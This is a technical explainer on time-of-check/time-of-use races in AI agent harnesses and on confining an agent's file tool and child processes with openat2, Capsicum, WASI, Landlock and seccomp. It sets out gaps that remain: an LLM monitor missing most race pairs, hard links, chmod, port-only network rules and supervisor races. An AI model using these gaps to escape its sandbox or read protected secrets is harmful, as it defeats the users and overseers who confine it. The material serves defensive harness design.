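Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey concern TOCTOU races in agents. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), studies what can change between two tool calls, such as when an agent reads a calendar and then books a meeting in a free slot. This gap can last seconds because the model has to interpret the first result before it makes the second call.

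Their test set, TOCTOU-Bench, comes from AgentDojo, a collection of 97 agent tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then went through the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand, and marked the task as vulnerable if a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. In total, they marked 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable.

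Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They suspect that the original requests were too explicit to leave the model much choice of tools. The second is a monitor that uses a language model to identify pairs of tools that could form a race, and stops the agent when such a pair comes up. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's own sequences and 14% in the plans the agent produced. The third fuses a risky pair of tools into a single operation, so the model no longer has to run between them. In the Slack environment, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

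With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (the agent's actual sequences of calls) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The paper doesn't explain how it counted the 12%. It must be a narrower measure than the hand labels, which marked 55 of 66 plans as vulnerable. If the percentages refer to the 66 tasks, the number with a vulnerability fell from about eight to about five.

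Fusing the tools made the biggest difference, but it only shortened the time available for a change. The fused tool still reads before it acts, and other people and programs can make changes in the remaining 0.07 seconds. That gap is about 2,500 times as long as the runc window, in which nearly a third of the ordinary attacks succeeded. Fusing also helps only with pairs that the monitor detects, and the monitor missed most of them.

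The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* blocks edits to any file the agent hasn't read in the current session. It also compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, to detect whether anything else has modified the file. This comparison can catch an edit that Ana makes while the model is generating its response. But the file can still change between the comparison and the write.

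*Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which covers similar races in agents that use web browsers, gives the usual advice for files, which is to avoid making a security decision about a name that can change and then using the name again. Ana's file tool can follow this advice by opening the file first and then checking the descriptor that the kernel returns. The descriptor still refers to the same file even if `release` becomes a link afterwards.

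## How can a guard check the file itself and not its name?

The race over `release/keys.toml` was possible because the kernel looked up the path twice. A safer file tool opens the file once and keeps using the resulting descriptor, which avoids the second lookup.

The general rule is to get a handle on the object, check the object through the handle, and act through the same handle. A program can easily break this rule at the last step if it checks the right object but then passes the object's name, rather than the handle, to another function.

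### Reading a file in the workspace

For Ana's file tool on Linux, the rule looks like this in simplified pseudocode:

```
# Once, before the agent runs its first command
root = open("/home/ana/shop", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY | O_CLOEXEC)

# For each request, with a path relative to the workspace
fd = openat2(root, path, flags = O_RDONLY | O_NONBLOCK | O_CLOEXEC,
             resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
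if fd failed with EAGAIN: try again, at most 5 times
if fd still failed: refuse                          # fail closed

info = fstat(fd)                                    # looks at the open file
if info.type is not REGULAR_FILE: close(fd); refuse # no devices or pipes
if (info.device, info.inode) in protected: close(fd); refuse

data = read(fd)                                     # no second lookup
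close(fd)
```

The harness opens the workspace directory once, and `root` keeps referring to that directory even if somebody renames it. For each request, `openat2` resolves the path starting from `root`. If a leftover process has already replaced `release` with a link to `/home/ana/private`, the call fails because RESOLVE_BENEATH rejects any path that leaves the starting directory. If the process makes the swap after the call, `fd` still refers to the template with dummy keys. In both cases, the tool never reads Ana's real keys.

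O_CLOEXEC closes the descriptor when the process loads a new program, so the commands that the harness starts don't inherit it. A named pipe is a file that carries data between processes, and according to Linux man-pages, opening one normally waits until another process opens the other end. Without O_NONBLOCK, a pipe at the requested path could freeze the harness before it checked the file's type.

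`fstat` reports on the file behind a descriptor without looking up any path. A newer call, `statx`, can do the same and returns more fields, but the Linux manual page *statx(2)* describes two problems. If a filesystem doesn't support a field, the kernel may fill in a dummy value, so the guard has to check the returned mask to see which fields are valid. The kernel may also collect the fields at slightly different moments, so if another process changes a file's owner and permissions during the call, the result can combine the new owner with the old permissions. The file's type, device and inode number stay the same while the descriptor is open, so they are safer to use in a rule.

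An open descriptor doesn't stop a process with write access from editing the file between `fstat` and `read`. If the guard also searches files for passwords before passing them to the model, it should search `data` after the read and return exactly those bytes.

### What the Linux options refuse

The older `openat` call and about two dozen related calls also take a directory descriptor. Linux man-pages gives the example of a program that creates `xxx.dep` only if `xxx` exists in the same directory. If the program uses full paths, a directory along the way could change between the check and the creation. The program can avoid this problem by using one directory descriptor for both steps, so that they happen in the same directory.

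But `openat` doesn't confine the path to the directory. It follows `..` and symbolic links out of the directory, and it ignores the descriptor if the path is absolute. Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which can confine the path. The descriptions in the table follow the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*, except the one for `O_NOFOLLOW`, an older option that `open` also accepts.

| Option | What it refuses | What it still allows |
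|---|---|---|
| O_NOFOLLOW | A symbolic link as the last component | Links in the directories before it |
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | Any step outside the starting directory, and every absolute path or absolute link | Relative links that stay inside |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | Any escape from the starting directory, which it treats as `/` | Absolute paths and links, reinterpreted from that directory |
| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | Symbolic links and magic links anywhere in the path | Absolute paths and `..` |
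| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | Magic links anywhere in the path | Ordinary symbolic links |
| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | Crossing a mount point | Links and `..` within the same mount |

RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT treat absolute links differently. Suppose the workspace is `/home/ana/shop` and a link inside it points to `/home/ana/shop/config/settings.toml`. RESOLVE_BENEATH refuses the link, although its target is inside the workspace. RESOLVE_IN_ROOT treats the workspace as the root, so it looks for `/home/ana/shop/home/ana/shop/config/settings.toml`, which probably doesn't exist but could be a different file. This makes sense for a container's filesystem, where absolute links are meant to start at the container's own root. RESOLVE_BENEATH is better for a workspace guard because a refusal is easier to notice than the wrong file.

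RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS is stricter and breaks more links, including Ana's `latest.toml`, even though that one leads to another file in the workspace. The manual recommends letting users turn the option off unless it serves a specific security purpose, because a system update can put a link into a path that used to have none.

Magic links resemble symbolic links but lead straight to an object, such as a file that some process has open. Most are in `/proc`, a directory where the kernel presents information about processes. A magic link inside a container may lead to an object outside the container. RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT currently also refuse magic links, but according to the manual this may change, so the pseudocode names RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS explicitly.

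A guard can use magic links itself. `O_PATH` gives it a reference to an object without opening the object. This helps when the path might lead to a device, because merely opening some devices has an effect. The guard can call `fstat` on this descriptor but can't read from it. After the check, it can get a readable descriptor by opening the first descriptor's entry in `/proc/self/fd`, which leads directly to the object it checked. Opening the original path again would bring back the race.

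O_PATH has two pitfalls. Opening a file with it requires permission to search the directories along the path but no permission on the file itself, so success doesn't show that the user may read the file. And if the last part of the path is a symbolic link, O_PATH with O_NOFOLLOW returns a descriptor for the link itself instead of failing, so the guard has to check the file type to detect this.

### When openat2 fails with EAGAIN

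With RESOLVE_BENEATH or RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, the kernel returns EAGAIN if it can't confirm that a `..` step stayed inside the starting directory. The caller may then try again.

Suppose the kernel has reached `shop/config/old` and the next component is `..`. If another process moves `old` out of the workspace at that moment, its parent is now a directory outside the workspace. The kernel normally prevents an escape by checking whether it has returned to the starting directory, but from the new location it might never pass through that directory. Axboe's *Commit fa7773de*, a change to the Linux source that includes documentation on path lookup, explains that the kernel therefore abandons the lookup and returns EAGAIN if the path contains a `..` and a rename has happened during the lookup.

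The kernel tracks these renames across the whole system, so a harmless one elsewhere can cause the same error, and a few retries are reasonable. The pseudocode limits the retries because a hostile process could keep renaming directories for as long as the guard kept trying. After five failures the guard refuses, so the attack causes only a failed read. EAGAIN has an unrelated meaning with RESOLVE_CACHED, which limits the lookup to what the kernel already has in memory. In that case the caller should retry without the option.

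This kind of lookup is hard to get right. The Linux developers modelled RESOLVE_BENEATH on FreeBSD's O_BENEATH but avoided a bug that, according to the Linux manual, made the original effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced O_BENEATH with O_RESOLVE_BENEATH, which works like the Linux version.

Without such a call, a guard can open the directories one at a time, each relative to the previous one's descriptor, as Commey's macOS broker does. This is simple enough if the guard refuses every link and every `..`, but a guard that has to support them must read each link and reproduce the kernel's logic, including how it handles a directory that moves during the walk.

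### Resolving links before validation

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, operates in a folder that the user selects. Anthropic's advice from building it is that a program must resolve symbolic links before it validates a path. Otherwise, a link inside an authorised folder can lead outside it.

Any guard that compares paths needs to resolve links before it validates the path. Suppose `/home/ana/shop/release` is already a link to `/home/ana/private`. A guard that validates first finds that `/home/ana/shop/release/keys.toml` matches the permitted prefix and allows the read. A guard that resolves first gets `/home/ana/private/keys.toml` and refuses.

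Resolving and checking a path isn't enough if the program then opens the path again, which was the mistake in Commey's early broker. `openat2` prevents this by resolving the path, checking containment and opening the file in one operation. The guard then makes all later checks through the resulting descriptor.

Resolving a path doesn't reveal hard links either. The path `/home/ana/shop/config/settings.toml` contains no symbolic link and lies inside the workspace, so it passes validation whether the guard checks it before or after resolving it. But it leads to inode 5012, which holds Ana's private deployment settings. The pseudocode catches this only because it compares the file's device and inode number with a list of protected objects.

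### Creating, renaming and deleting

A file that doesn't exist yet has no inode to check, so the guard has to hold its parent directory. To create `config/new.toml`, the harness changes the procedure as follows:

```
dir = openat2(root, "config", flags = O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY | O_CLOEXEC,
              resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
check the directory with fstat(dir), and the name "new.toml"
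fd = openat(dir, "new.toml", O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_EXCL | O_CLOEXEC)
```

O_CREAT and O_EXCL together create the file only if nothing already has that name, including a symbolic link, wherever it points. Because the harness has `dir` open, replacing an earlier directory with a link no longer redirects the new file. The guard must pass `openat` a single name, because a slash would make the lookup go through directories the guard hasn't checked.

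The guard still needs a separate rule for file names. Programs treat some names specially, such as `.vscode/tasks.json`, and the guard can't detect this from a new file's inode.

Linux can also create a file with no name, using `O_TMPFILE`. The harness writes the contents, sets the permissions and then calls `linkat` to name the finished file in one step, so no other program finds a half-written file under that name. Only some filesystems support this, including the common ext4, XFS and Btrfs.

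To overwrite an existing file, a guard should open it without O_TRUNC, check the descriptor with `fstat`, and only then empty the file through the descriptor. O_TRUNC empties a file as part of opening it, so a guard that uses this option may erase the wrong file before checking it.

Renaming and deleting are harder because they change directory entries. `renameat` takes a directory descriptor and a name for both the old and new locations, and `unlinkat`, which deletes, takes a single descriptor and name. On Linux, neither call has an option to proceed only if the name still refers to a particular inode, so another process can put a different file at `old.log` after the guard has checked it. Holding a descriptor for the parent directory limits the damage to entries in that directory, and if the new entry is a symbolic link, `unlinkat` removes the link, not its target.

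If deleting the wrong file would be serious, the harness can first rename the entry into a directory that the agent's processes can't access. It then checks the inode there and either deletes the file or puts it back. This works only within one filesystem.

A descriptor also doesn't fix a directory's location. If another process moves `config` out of the workspace after the check, the new file is created inside `config` at its new location. This is less useful to an attacker than swapping in a link, because the process moving the directory needs write access to both the old and the new parent directory.

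### How long an inode number identifies a file

Suppose Ana's guard protects `/home/ana/private/deploy.toml`, which is inode 5012 on device 8:2. The guard could store either the file's path or its device and inode numbers. Each row of the table starts from this situation.

| What happens | Where the name in question now leads | Rule on the path | Rule on device and inode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana adds a hard link, `shop/config/settings.toml` | Inode 5012 | Misses the new name | Still protects the file |
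| Ana renames the file to `deploy-old.toml` | Inode 5012 | Misses the new name | Still protects the file |
| An editor saves a new file and renames it to `deploy.toml` | Inode 5090 | Still protects `deploy.toml` | Misses the new file |
| An administrator bind-mounts `private` at `/srv/view` | Inode 5012, through another mount | Misses `/srv/view/deploy.toml` | Still protects the file |
| Ana deletes the file, and a new `shop/notes.txt` gets its number | Inode 5012, now an unrelated file | Ignores the notes, correctly | Blocks the notes by mistake |

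A bind mount makes an existing directory available at a second path. A file in that directory has the same device and inode number at both paths but a different mount ID, which `statx` also reports. A guard needs the mount ID if its rules depend on how the agent reached a file, for example through a read-only mount. The kernel can reuse the older kind of mount ID, but since Linux 6.8 `statx` can return a kind that is not reused until the system reboots.

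The third row is the most dangerous for a guard that relies on inode numbers. Many editors save files this way, so one ordinary save can leave Ana's current credentials in an unprotected inode. A rule on the `private` directory still protects the credentials if the guard checks a file's parent directories as well as the file itself. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combines device-and-inode keys with this parent-directory check.

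Inode number reuse is a security problem in a list of approved files, because a new file can inherit a deleted file's approval. In a list of forbidden files, it is only a nuisance. The Linux manual page *open_by_handle_at(2)* shows how easily reuse happens. In its example, a user deletes a text file and quickly recreates it with the same contents, and the new file happens to get the old inode number, 4072121.

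The example also shows a stronger identifier, the file handle, which a program gets from `name_to_handle_at`. The kernel rejects the old handle as stale even though the name, contents and inode number all match. Programs can compare handles to check whether two objects seen at different times are the same. Opening a file by its handle requires a special privilege, and some filesystems don't support handles at all. For short periods, it is simpler to keep a descriptor open, because a local filesystem can't reuse a file's inode number while a process has that file open.

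Device files have a further pair of numbers, which identify the device the file represents. The *inode(7)* page of the Linux manual distinguishes that device from the one that stores the inode. A guard that expects a particular device has to check these numbers. In November 2025, NVD's *CVE 2025 31133* (2025) reported that runc had not sufficiently verified that a container's `/dev/null` was the genuine device before using it to hide other files. This flaw could let a program escape the container.

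### When the contents matter

Unlike an inode number, a content hash shows whether the bytes are the same, wherever they are stored. Editing `deploy.sh` in place changes its hash but not its inode number. If the script is copied, the copy has the same hash and a new inode number.

A hash is the right check when Ana has approved a particular script, because editing the script changes its hash. In the OpenClaw flaw that let an attacker edit a script after approval, comparing device and inode numbers would have missed an edit made in place. Hashes are much weaker for protecting a secret. A rule that blocks files with the same hash as Ana's key file won't block a copy with an added blank line.

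A script can change after the guard hashes it but before it runs. The harness can avoid this by copying the script to a place where the agent can't write, then hashing and running the copy. Some Linux filesystems also offer fs-verity, which makes a file permanently unwritable and checks everything read from it against a hash of the whole file. The guard can use `statx` to check whether a file has this protection. It should do so on an open descriptor, because fs-verity protects the inode and the name can still be switched to another file.

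### Process numbers

Process IDs have the same weakness as file names. Suppose the harness has to stop the leftover process that swapped the `release` directory, and has recorded its ID as 4312. If that process ends before the harness sends the signal, the kernel can give 4312 to a new process, perhaps Ana's text editor, and the signal then kills the editor.

A pidfd is a file descriptor that refers to one process. If that process has ended, a signal sent through the pidfd fails instead of reaching a newer process with the same process ID, according to the Linux manual page *pidfd_send_signal(2)*. The harness can also wait on a pidfd to learn when the process ends.

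The harness has to obtain the pidfd before Linux can reuse the process number. It can normally call `pidfd_open` with the number of its own child, even after the child has ended, because Linux reserves the number until the parent collects the child's exit status. The Linux manual page *pidfd_open(2)* lists the exceptions, such as when the parent has told the kernel to discard exit statuses or another part of the program has already collected this one. In those cases the harness should create the child with the `CLONE_PIDFD` option, which returns the pidfd when the process is created. For a process that isn't its child, the harness should open the pidfd first and then confirm that it refers to the right process.

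A pidfd identifies a process but not the program running in it. If the guard approves a process because it is running the test runner, and the process then loads a different program, the pidfd stays valid. The pidfd also doesn't cover the process's children, so stopping the test runner can leave the package installer running.

### Giving a program only directory handles

`openat2` restricts only the program that calls it. According to the Linux manual, its main use is to let trusted programs restrict how the kernel resolves untrusted paths. That suits the harness's file tool, but the processes that `./run-tests` starts call plain `open`. Even in the harness, if one rarely used tool still calls plain `open`, the agent can use it to reach files outside the workspace.

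Capability systems don't depend on every call being right. A capability is a handle that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. A program without a handle leading to an object can't reach that object by name.

*Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, presented a framework of this kind for FreeBSD. A process makes one call to enter capability mode, and from then on can't use system-wide names such as ordinary file paths and process numbers. According to *Capsicum(4)*, the process keeps only the rights explicitly delegated to it, for example through file descriptors. Its future children inherit the restriction, and no process can switch it off. FreeBSD developers say that absolute paths fail and relative paths work only with an explicit directory descriptor.

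Capsicum also limits what a program can do with a descriptor. *Towards oblivious sandboxing* points out that on most Unix-like systems, a user can open a read-only file for reading and then use the descriptor to make the file writable. The descriptor identifies the file reliably but restricts the user very little. In FreeBSD 10 and later, every descriptor has an explicit set of rights, which a program can reduce before passing the descriptor on.

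WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, applies the same idea to WebAssembly, a portable program format that runs in a separate runtime. WASI's *Security* contrasts this approach with ambient authority, where a process can reach whatever its user can. A WebAssembly program starts with no access to the outside world and gets only what the host grants. According to wasi-filesystem's *path resolution*, WASI's file functions take a directory handle and a relative path. They refuse a path that leaves the directory and comes back, because the result would reveal whether directories outside it exist. Wasmtime, one of the runtimes, lets the host make each granted directory read-only or writable.

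The kernel enforces the boundary in Capsicum, while the runtime enforces it in WASI. A flaw in a WASI runtime could therefore expose everything the runtime can access, which on Ana's laptop means all her files unless something else confines the runtime. Neither design solves the hard-link problem by itself, because a handle for `shop` also gives access to `config/settings.toml`, which is a hard link to Ana's private file.

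The main obstacle for Ana is that her existing tools rely on ambient authority. Her shell, test runner and package installer open absolute paths such as `/usr/bin/git` and start other programs. Watson and colleagues had to adapt FreeBSD's utilities and the Chromium browser to Capsicum, and WASI requires each program to be compiled to WebAssembly. FreeBSD developers have a proof of concept that lets a process choose which directory descriptors the kernel uses to resolve ordinary paths, so programs don't have to pass a descriptor to every call. Directory handles are easier to adopt in the harness's own file tool, which is small and needs access to little beyond the workspace.

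## How can an ordinary Linux process confine itself and its children?

The programs that `./run-tests` starts don't use the harness's directory handles, so the kernel has to check the files they open. The harness has to set up these checks with Ana's ordinary permissions, since few developers would let an agent's software run as administrator.

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets any process give up some of its own access. The kernel documentation, written by Landlock's maintainer (Salaün, 2026), describes it as an extra layer on top of the machine's existing access controls. It can refuse operations that those controls would allow, but it can't override their denials.

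### Four steps before the command runs

If the harness confined itself, the rules would also restrict its own file tool and settings. Instead, it can start a child process that confines itself and then loads the command. In simplified pseudocode, with `root` as the workspace descriptor that the harness opened before the agent's first command:

```
# In the child process. If any step fails, refuse to run the command.
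if landlock_version() < 9: refuse

# 1. Declare what to control
rules = create_ruleset(
    files  = all filesystem rights in version 9,
    scopes = SIGNAL, ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET)

# 2. Attach permissions to directories
usr = open("/usr", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC)
add_rule(rules, usr,  EXECUTE, READ_FILE, READ_DIR)
add_rule(rules, root, EXECUTE, READ_FILE, READ_DIR, WRITE_FILE, TRUNCATE,
                      MAKE_REG, MAKE_DIR, MAKE_SYM,
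                      REMOVE_FILE, REMOVE_DIR, REFER)

# 3. Give up the ability to gain privileges
set no_new_privs

# 4. Apply the rules
restrict_self(rules)
load ./run-tests
```

Landlock refuses only the kinds of operation that the program declared in the first step. If the program left out WRITE_FILE, Landlock would not restrict writing anywhere. This keeps a kernel update from breaking older programs, which can't have declared rights that didn't exist when they were written. The one exception is REFER, the right to move or link files between directories, which Landlock refuses unless a rule grants it, even if the program didn't declare it.

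Each rule in the second step takes a descriptor, so it applies to the directory the harness opened, even if that directory is renamed or another takes its name. No rule grants access to `/home/ana/private`, which is enough to make Ana's keys unreadable. In practice, the tests would need a few more rules, such as permission to read network settings in `/etc` and write to a temporary directory.

The third step sets an attribute called `no_new_privs`, which prevents the process from gaining privileges when it loads a program. Without it, a set-user-ID program started by a confined process would run with the authority of the program's owner, but under restrictions that its programmers never expected. An attacker might be able to exploit the resulting errors, so Landlock requires this step from ordinary processes. As a result, `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator, doesn't work inside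 the sandbox.

After the fourth step, the process can add restrictions but has no way to remove them.

### Walking up from the object

When the test runner opens a file, the kernel resolves the path as usual. Landlock then checks for rules on the resolved file and on each parent directory above it. It allows the open if the rules it finds grant every right the program asked for. The table shows the result for several operations in Ana's test run.

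| Operation | What the walk finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run `/usr/bin/git` | The rule on `/usr` | Allowed |
| Create `shop/report.txt` | The rule on `shop` | Allowed |
| Read `/home/ana/private/keys.toml` | No rule | Refused |
| Read `shop/release/keys.toml`, the template with dummy keys | The rule on `shop` | Allowed |
| The same read after `release` becomes a link to `private` | No rule, because the walk starts at the real keys | Refused |
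| Read `shop/config/settings.toml`, the hard link to `private/deploy.toml` | The rule on `shop` | Allowed |

The test runner therefore gains no extra access by replacing the `release` directory with a link. These rules don't apply to the harness's own file tool, so it still needs `openat2`.

The last row shows a gap in the confinement. A file with two hard links can be reached through two parent directories, and Landlock checks only the one the program used and the directories above it. The project already contained a hard link to Ana's private deployment settings before the session, so the agent's programs can read them. A harness could check the workspace beforehand for regular files with a hard-link count above one.

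Landlock does stop the agent from making a new link of this kind. A process can link or move a file from one directory to another only if it has the REFER right on both and would gain no new rights to the file. If Ana also gave the agent read-only access to a directory of documents, the test script couldn't move a document into `shop` to make it writable.

Rules also apply through bind mounts, because the original and mounted paths lead to the same directories and the walk finds the same rules. An overlay filesystem, common in containers, combines several directories into one merged view. But Landlock treats the merged view and each underlying directory as separate trees, so a rule on one has no effect on the others. A harness in a container has to attach its rules to the merged view, because its programs open files there.

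### Excluding one file from an allowed directory

Landlock has no rule that would let the harness's programmer allow reading everything in `/home/ana` and then exclude `private`. The walk up from `private/keys.toml` would reach `/home/ana`, where reading is permitted, and the kernel would allow the read. A stricter rule on `private` wouldn't change the result, because one rule that grants the right is enough.

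The harness therefore has to list the directories the tests need and leave out their common parent. Salaün recommends setting permissions as far down the tree as possible anyway, so that a directory's rights don't depend on where it is.

Files inside the workspace are harder to protect. Ana's project might contain `.env`, a file of passwords that the shop needs when it runs, or `.claude/settings.json`, which can hold commands that later run outside the sandbox. To make `.env` unreadable, the harness would have to remove READ_FILE from the rule on `shop` and grant it separately on every other file and directory inside. The test runner could then create `report.txt` at the top level of the project but couldn't read it back, because the file didn't exist when the harness wrote the rules. Removing WRITE_FILE to protect the settings file from changes would cause the same problem for writing.

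Moving the passwords out of the workspace is usually simpler. A settings file that has to stay there needs a different mechanism, such as a read-only mount over it.

### Children and added layers

Every process the test runner starts inherits the rules, including the package installer and anything the installer starts. The harness therefore doesn't have to predict which programs a script will run. The tool-call guard in the `build.sh` example failed because it depended on that prediction.

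A confined process can apply another ruleset to itself. Suppose the installer applies one that permits reading the whole filesystem. The kernel adds it as a second layer, and both layers and the ordinary file permissions must then allow an access. The first layer still has no rule that covers `private`, so the installer still can't read it. If the second ruleset instead covers only the directory for downloaded libraries, the installer loses access to the rest of the project. A program can therefore restrict itself without knowing whether a harness has already restricted it. A process can have at most 16 layers, and a program that tries to add another gets an error.

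The rules apply to a single thread, a strand of execution that may share its process's memory with others. Other threads already running stay unrestricted. This doesn't affect the child in the pseudocode, which has only one thread. If a harness confined itself after starting several threads, the others would remain outside the sandbox unless it used an option, added in version 8, that covers all of them at once.

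The test script could get around the file rules if it could take control of Ana's text editor and make it open the keys. Linux's debugging interface, `ptrace`, lets one process read another's memory and change what it does. Landlock lets a confined process use `ptrace` only on processes under the same or tighter restrictions. The SIGNAL scope in the pseudocode also keeps the script from sending signals to programs outside the sandbox, including signals that would stop them.

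### Files opened before the rules apply

Landlock checks a file when a process opens it, so files and directories that are already open stay usable. If the harness had read a setting from `private/deploy.toml` and let the test runner inherit the descriptor, the test runner could read the whole file. O_CLOEXEC prevents this for files the harness opens itself. A library inside the harness may have opened others without that option, so it is safest to close every descriptor the command doesn't need before loading the command.

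The command normally keeps three descriptors, for input, output and error messages, which may be connected to Ana's terminal. The right that restricts device commands doesn't cover a terminal that was already open. On older Linux systems, a program could use device commands to control other programs on the same terminal, so Salaün advises closing these descriptors on those systems or reopening them without the right.

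A harness can also use this behaviour to give tests a single certificate from outside the workspace. It opens the file and passes on a read-only descriptor, so it doesn't need to add a rule for the directory that contains the file.

### What each version added

Landlock's developers number the versions of its interface, and a program can ask the kernel which one it supports.

| Version | Linux release | What it added |
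|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Control over reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | A right to move and link files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | Control over truncating files, which means cutting them short or emptying them |
| 4 | 6.7 | Control over TCP connections, by port |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control over device commands |
| 6 | 6.12 | Control over signals and abstract UNIX sockets outside the sandbox |
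| 7 | 6.15 | Options for logging refusals |
| 8 | 7.0 | An option to confine all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Control over UNIX sockets that have a path |
| 10 | 7.2 | Control over UDP traffic, by port, and a way to silence expected refusals in the log |
| 11 | 7.3 | An option to set `no_new_privs` only if the rules take effect |
| 12 | Later than 7.3 | Control over Linux capabilities and namespaces |

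Early versions of Landlock had some serious gaps. For example, on a kernel with version 1 or 2, a program that Landlock blocks from writing to a file can still empty it if Ana's own permissions allow that.

Version 9 added control over connections to UNIX sockets that have a path like a file. Programs on the same machine use these sockets to communicate. Many developers run a key agent, a background program that holds unlocked private keys and signs login requests for any program that connects to its socket. On an older kernel, Ana's test script could use her keys through that socket without opening the key file. The pseudocode handles the right to connect to sockets with paths but grants it nowhere, so the script can reach only those whose servers were started inside the sandbox.

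The logging in version 7 helps explain error codes. According to Salaün (2025), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v6.15-rc1*, a log record contains the policy that caused the refusal, the missing right and the object involved. But by default the kernel logs refusals only for the program that applied the rules to itself. In Ana's case the child applies the rules and then loads `./run-tests`, so the kernel won't log the refusals she would most want to know about unless the harness sets a further option.

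Version 12 adds controls on privileges. Linux capabilities, which have little in common with Capsicum's handles, divide an administrator's power into parts, such as the right to configure the network. An ordinary process can get all of them by creating a new user namespace, which has its own set of user IDs. They apply only within that namespace, but they let the process run kernel code that it normally can't reach. Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, lists several kernel flaws that attackers could exploit only by this route. The current documentation covers the new controls, but Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, does not list them among the changes for Linux 7.3. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* gives October 18 as the release date for that kernel.

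Developers disagree about what to do on an older kernel. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which the program drops any right the kernel doesn't support and applies the rest. His example code carries on even if Landlock is missing altogether. That makes sense for a document viewer, where partial protection against the program's own bugs is still useful. It is a poor fit for Ana's harness, because she decides what to let the agent do on the assumption that it can't read `private`. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents that refuses to start on anything below version 6. The pseudocode is stricter still and requires Linux 7.1, which many machines don't yet run. A harness that accepts an older kernel should at least tell the user which protections are missing.

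### What remains uncovered

Even the newest version leaves some file operations unrestricted. A confined process can still call `stat`, which reports a file's size, owner and timestamps, so it can find out that `private/keys.toml` exists and when Ana last changed it. It can also call `chmod`, which changes permissions. The test script couldn't read the keys, but it could make them readable to other users who can reach the directory. Landlock also can't restrict changes to a file's owner, timestamps or extended attributes.

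Network rules apply to port numbers, not destinations. A rule that allows port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, allows connections to every server on the internet that uses it. The TCP rules also don't cover some related protocols, such as SCTP. A proposal to control which kinds of socket a process may create was still under review in July 2026.

Under Landlock, a process with any file restrictions can't mount filesystems, so a test that builds its own container may fail inside the sandbox.

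Landlock comes closer than most of the kernel to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse, although its access decisions still depend on the rest of the kernel being correct. For Linux 7.3, Salaün counted 2,571 lines of code and reported that the tests exercised 91.6% of them. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* gave 2,105 lines before the changes for Linux 7.1, so the module grew by about a fifth in four months.

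### Filtering system calls

Seccomp can close some of these gaps because it restricts system calls, whatever kind of object they act on. A process installs a filter, a short program that the kernel runs each time the process makes a system call. The filter can allow the call, make it fail with an error, or end the process. Like Landlock's rules, the filter passes to child processes and is permanent.

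The filter receives the system call's number and the values of its arguments in the processor's registers. Some calls, such as `socket`, take only plain numbers. The three arguments to `socket` specify the kind of socket, so a filter can refuse SCTP sockets and others that Landlock's rules don't cover. A filter can also refuse `chmod` completely, although build tools often need it.

A path doesn't fit in a register, so when the test runner calls `open`, the register holds a pointer, the memory address where the text `config/settings.toml` begins. The filter receives only that address and can't read the text stored there. It can therefore block every `open` call or none, but it can't allow the settings file and block the keys.

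The `clone` call, which starts a process, takes its options in a register, so a system-call filter can refuse calls that would create a new namespace and allow the rest. The newer `clone3` takes its options in a block of memory, which the filter can't read. Salaün notes that container software therefore has to block `clone3` entirely, including its harmless uses.

Letting filters read memory would be a poor solution because threads share their process's memory. One thread could make a call with an approved path, and another could overwrite the path after the filter read it but before the kernel did. This is the same race as in the `release` example, except that memory changes instead of a directory.

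### Referring a call to a supervisor

A seccomp filter can also refer a system call to another process, called a supervisor. The kernel pauses the calling thread and notifies the supervisor, which can read the path or address from the program's memory. The supervisor can then make the call fail, do the work itself and return a result, or tell the kernel to continue with the call.

Continuing brings the race back. Suppose the package installer may connect only to `packages.example`:

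1. The installer calls `connect` with a pointer to an address. The kernel pauses the calling thread and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor reads the address from the installer's memory and finds that it is the approved one.
3. Another thread of the installer, which is still running, writes a different address to the same place.
4. The supervisor tells the kernel to continue. The kernel now carries out the call in the normal way, which includes reading the address from memory, and connects to the new one.

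Because of this, the Linux man-pages warn that the notification mechanism is not meant for implementing security policy. The supervisor can safely let a call continue if a wrong decision would do no harm, for example because Landlock will still check the object.

For other calls, the supervisor can avoid the race by performing the operation itself. In Sandlock, the supervisor copies the address into its own memory and checks the copy. It then obtains a duplicate of the installer's socket descriptor, which refers to the same socket, and calls `connect` on it with the checked address. This connects the installer's socket, and the supervisor reports success. The original call never continues, so the kernel never rereads the address from the installer's memory. Before and after each read, the supervisor also confirms with the kernel that the paused call is still pending, in case the process has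 ended and a new one has reused its process ID.

This is harder for files because a supervisor that opens a file for another process uses its own permissions and must resolve the path exactly as the kernel would for that process. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026, Linux 7.0 edition) warns of races, as Wright and colleagues do, and adds that such a supervisor can reproduce the kernel's behaviour incorrectly.

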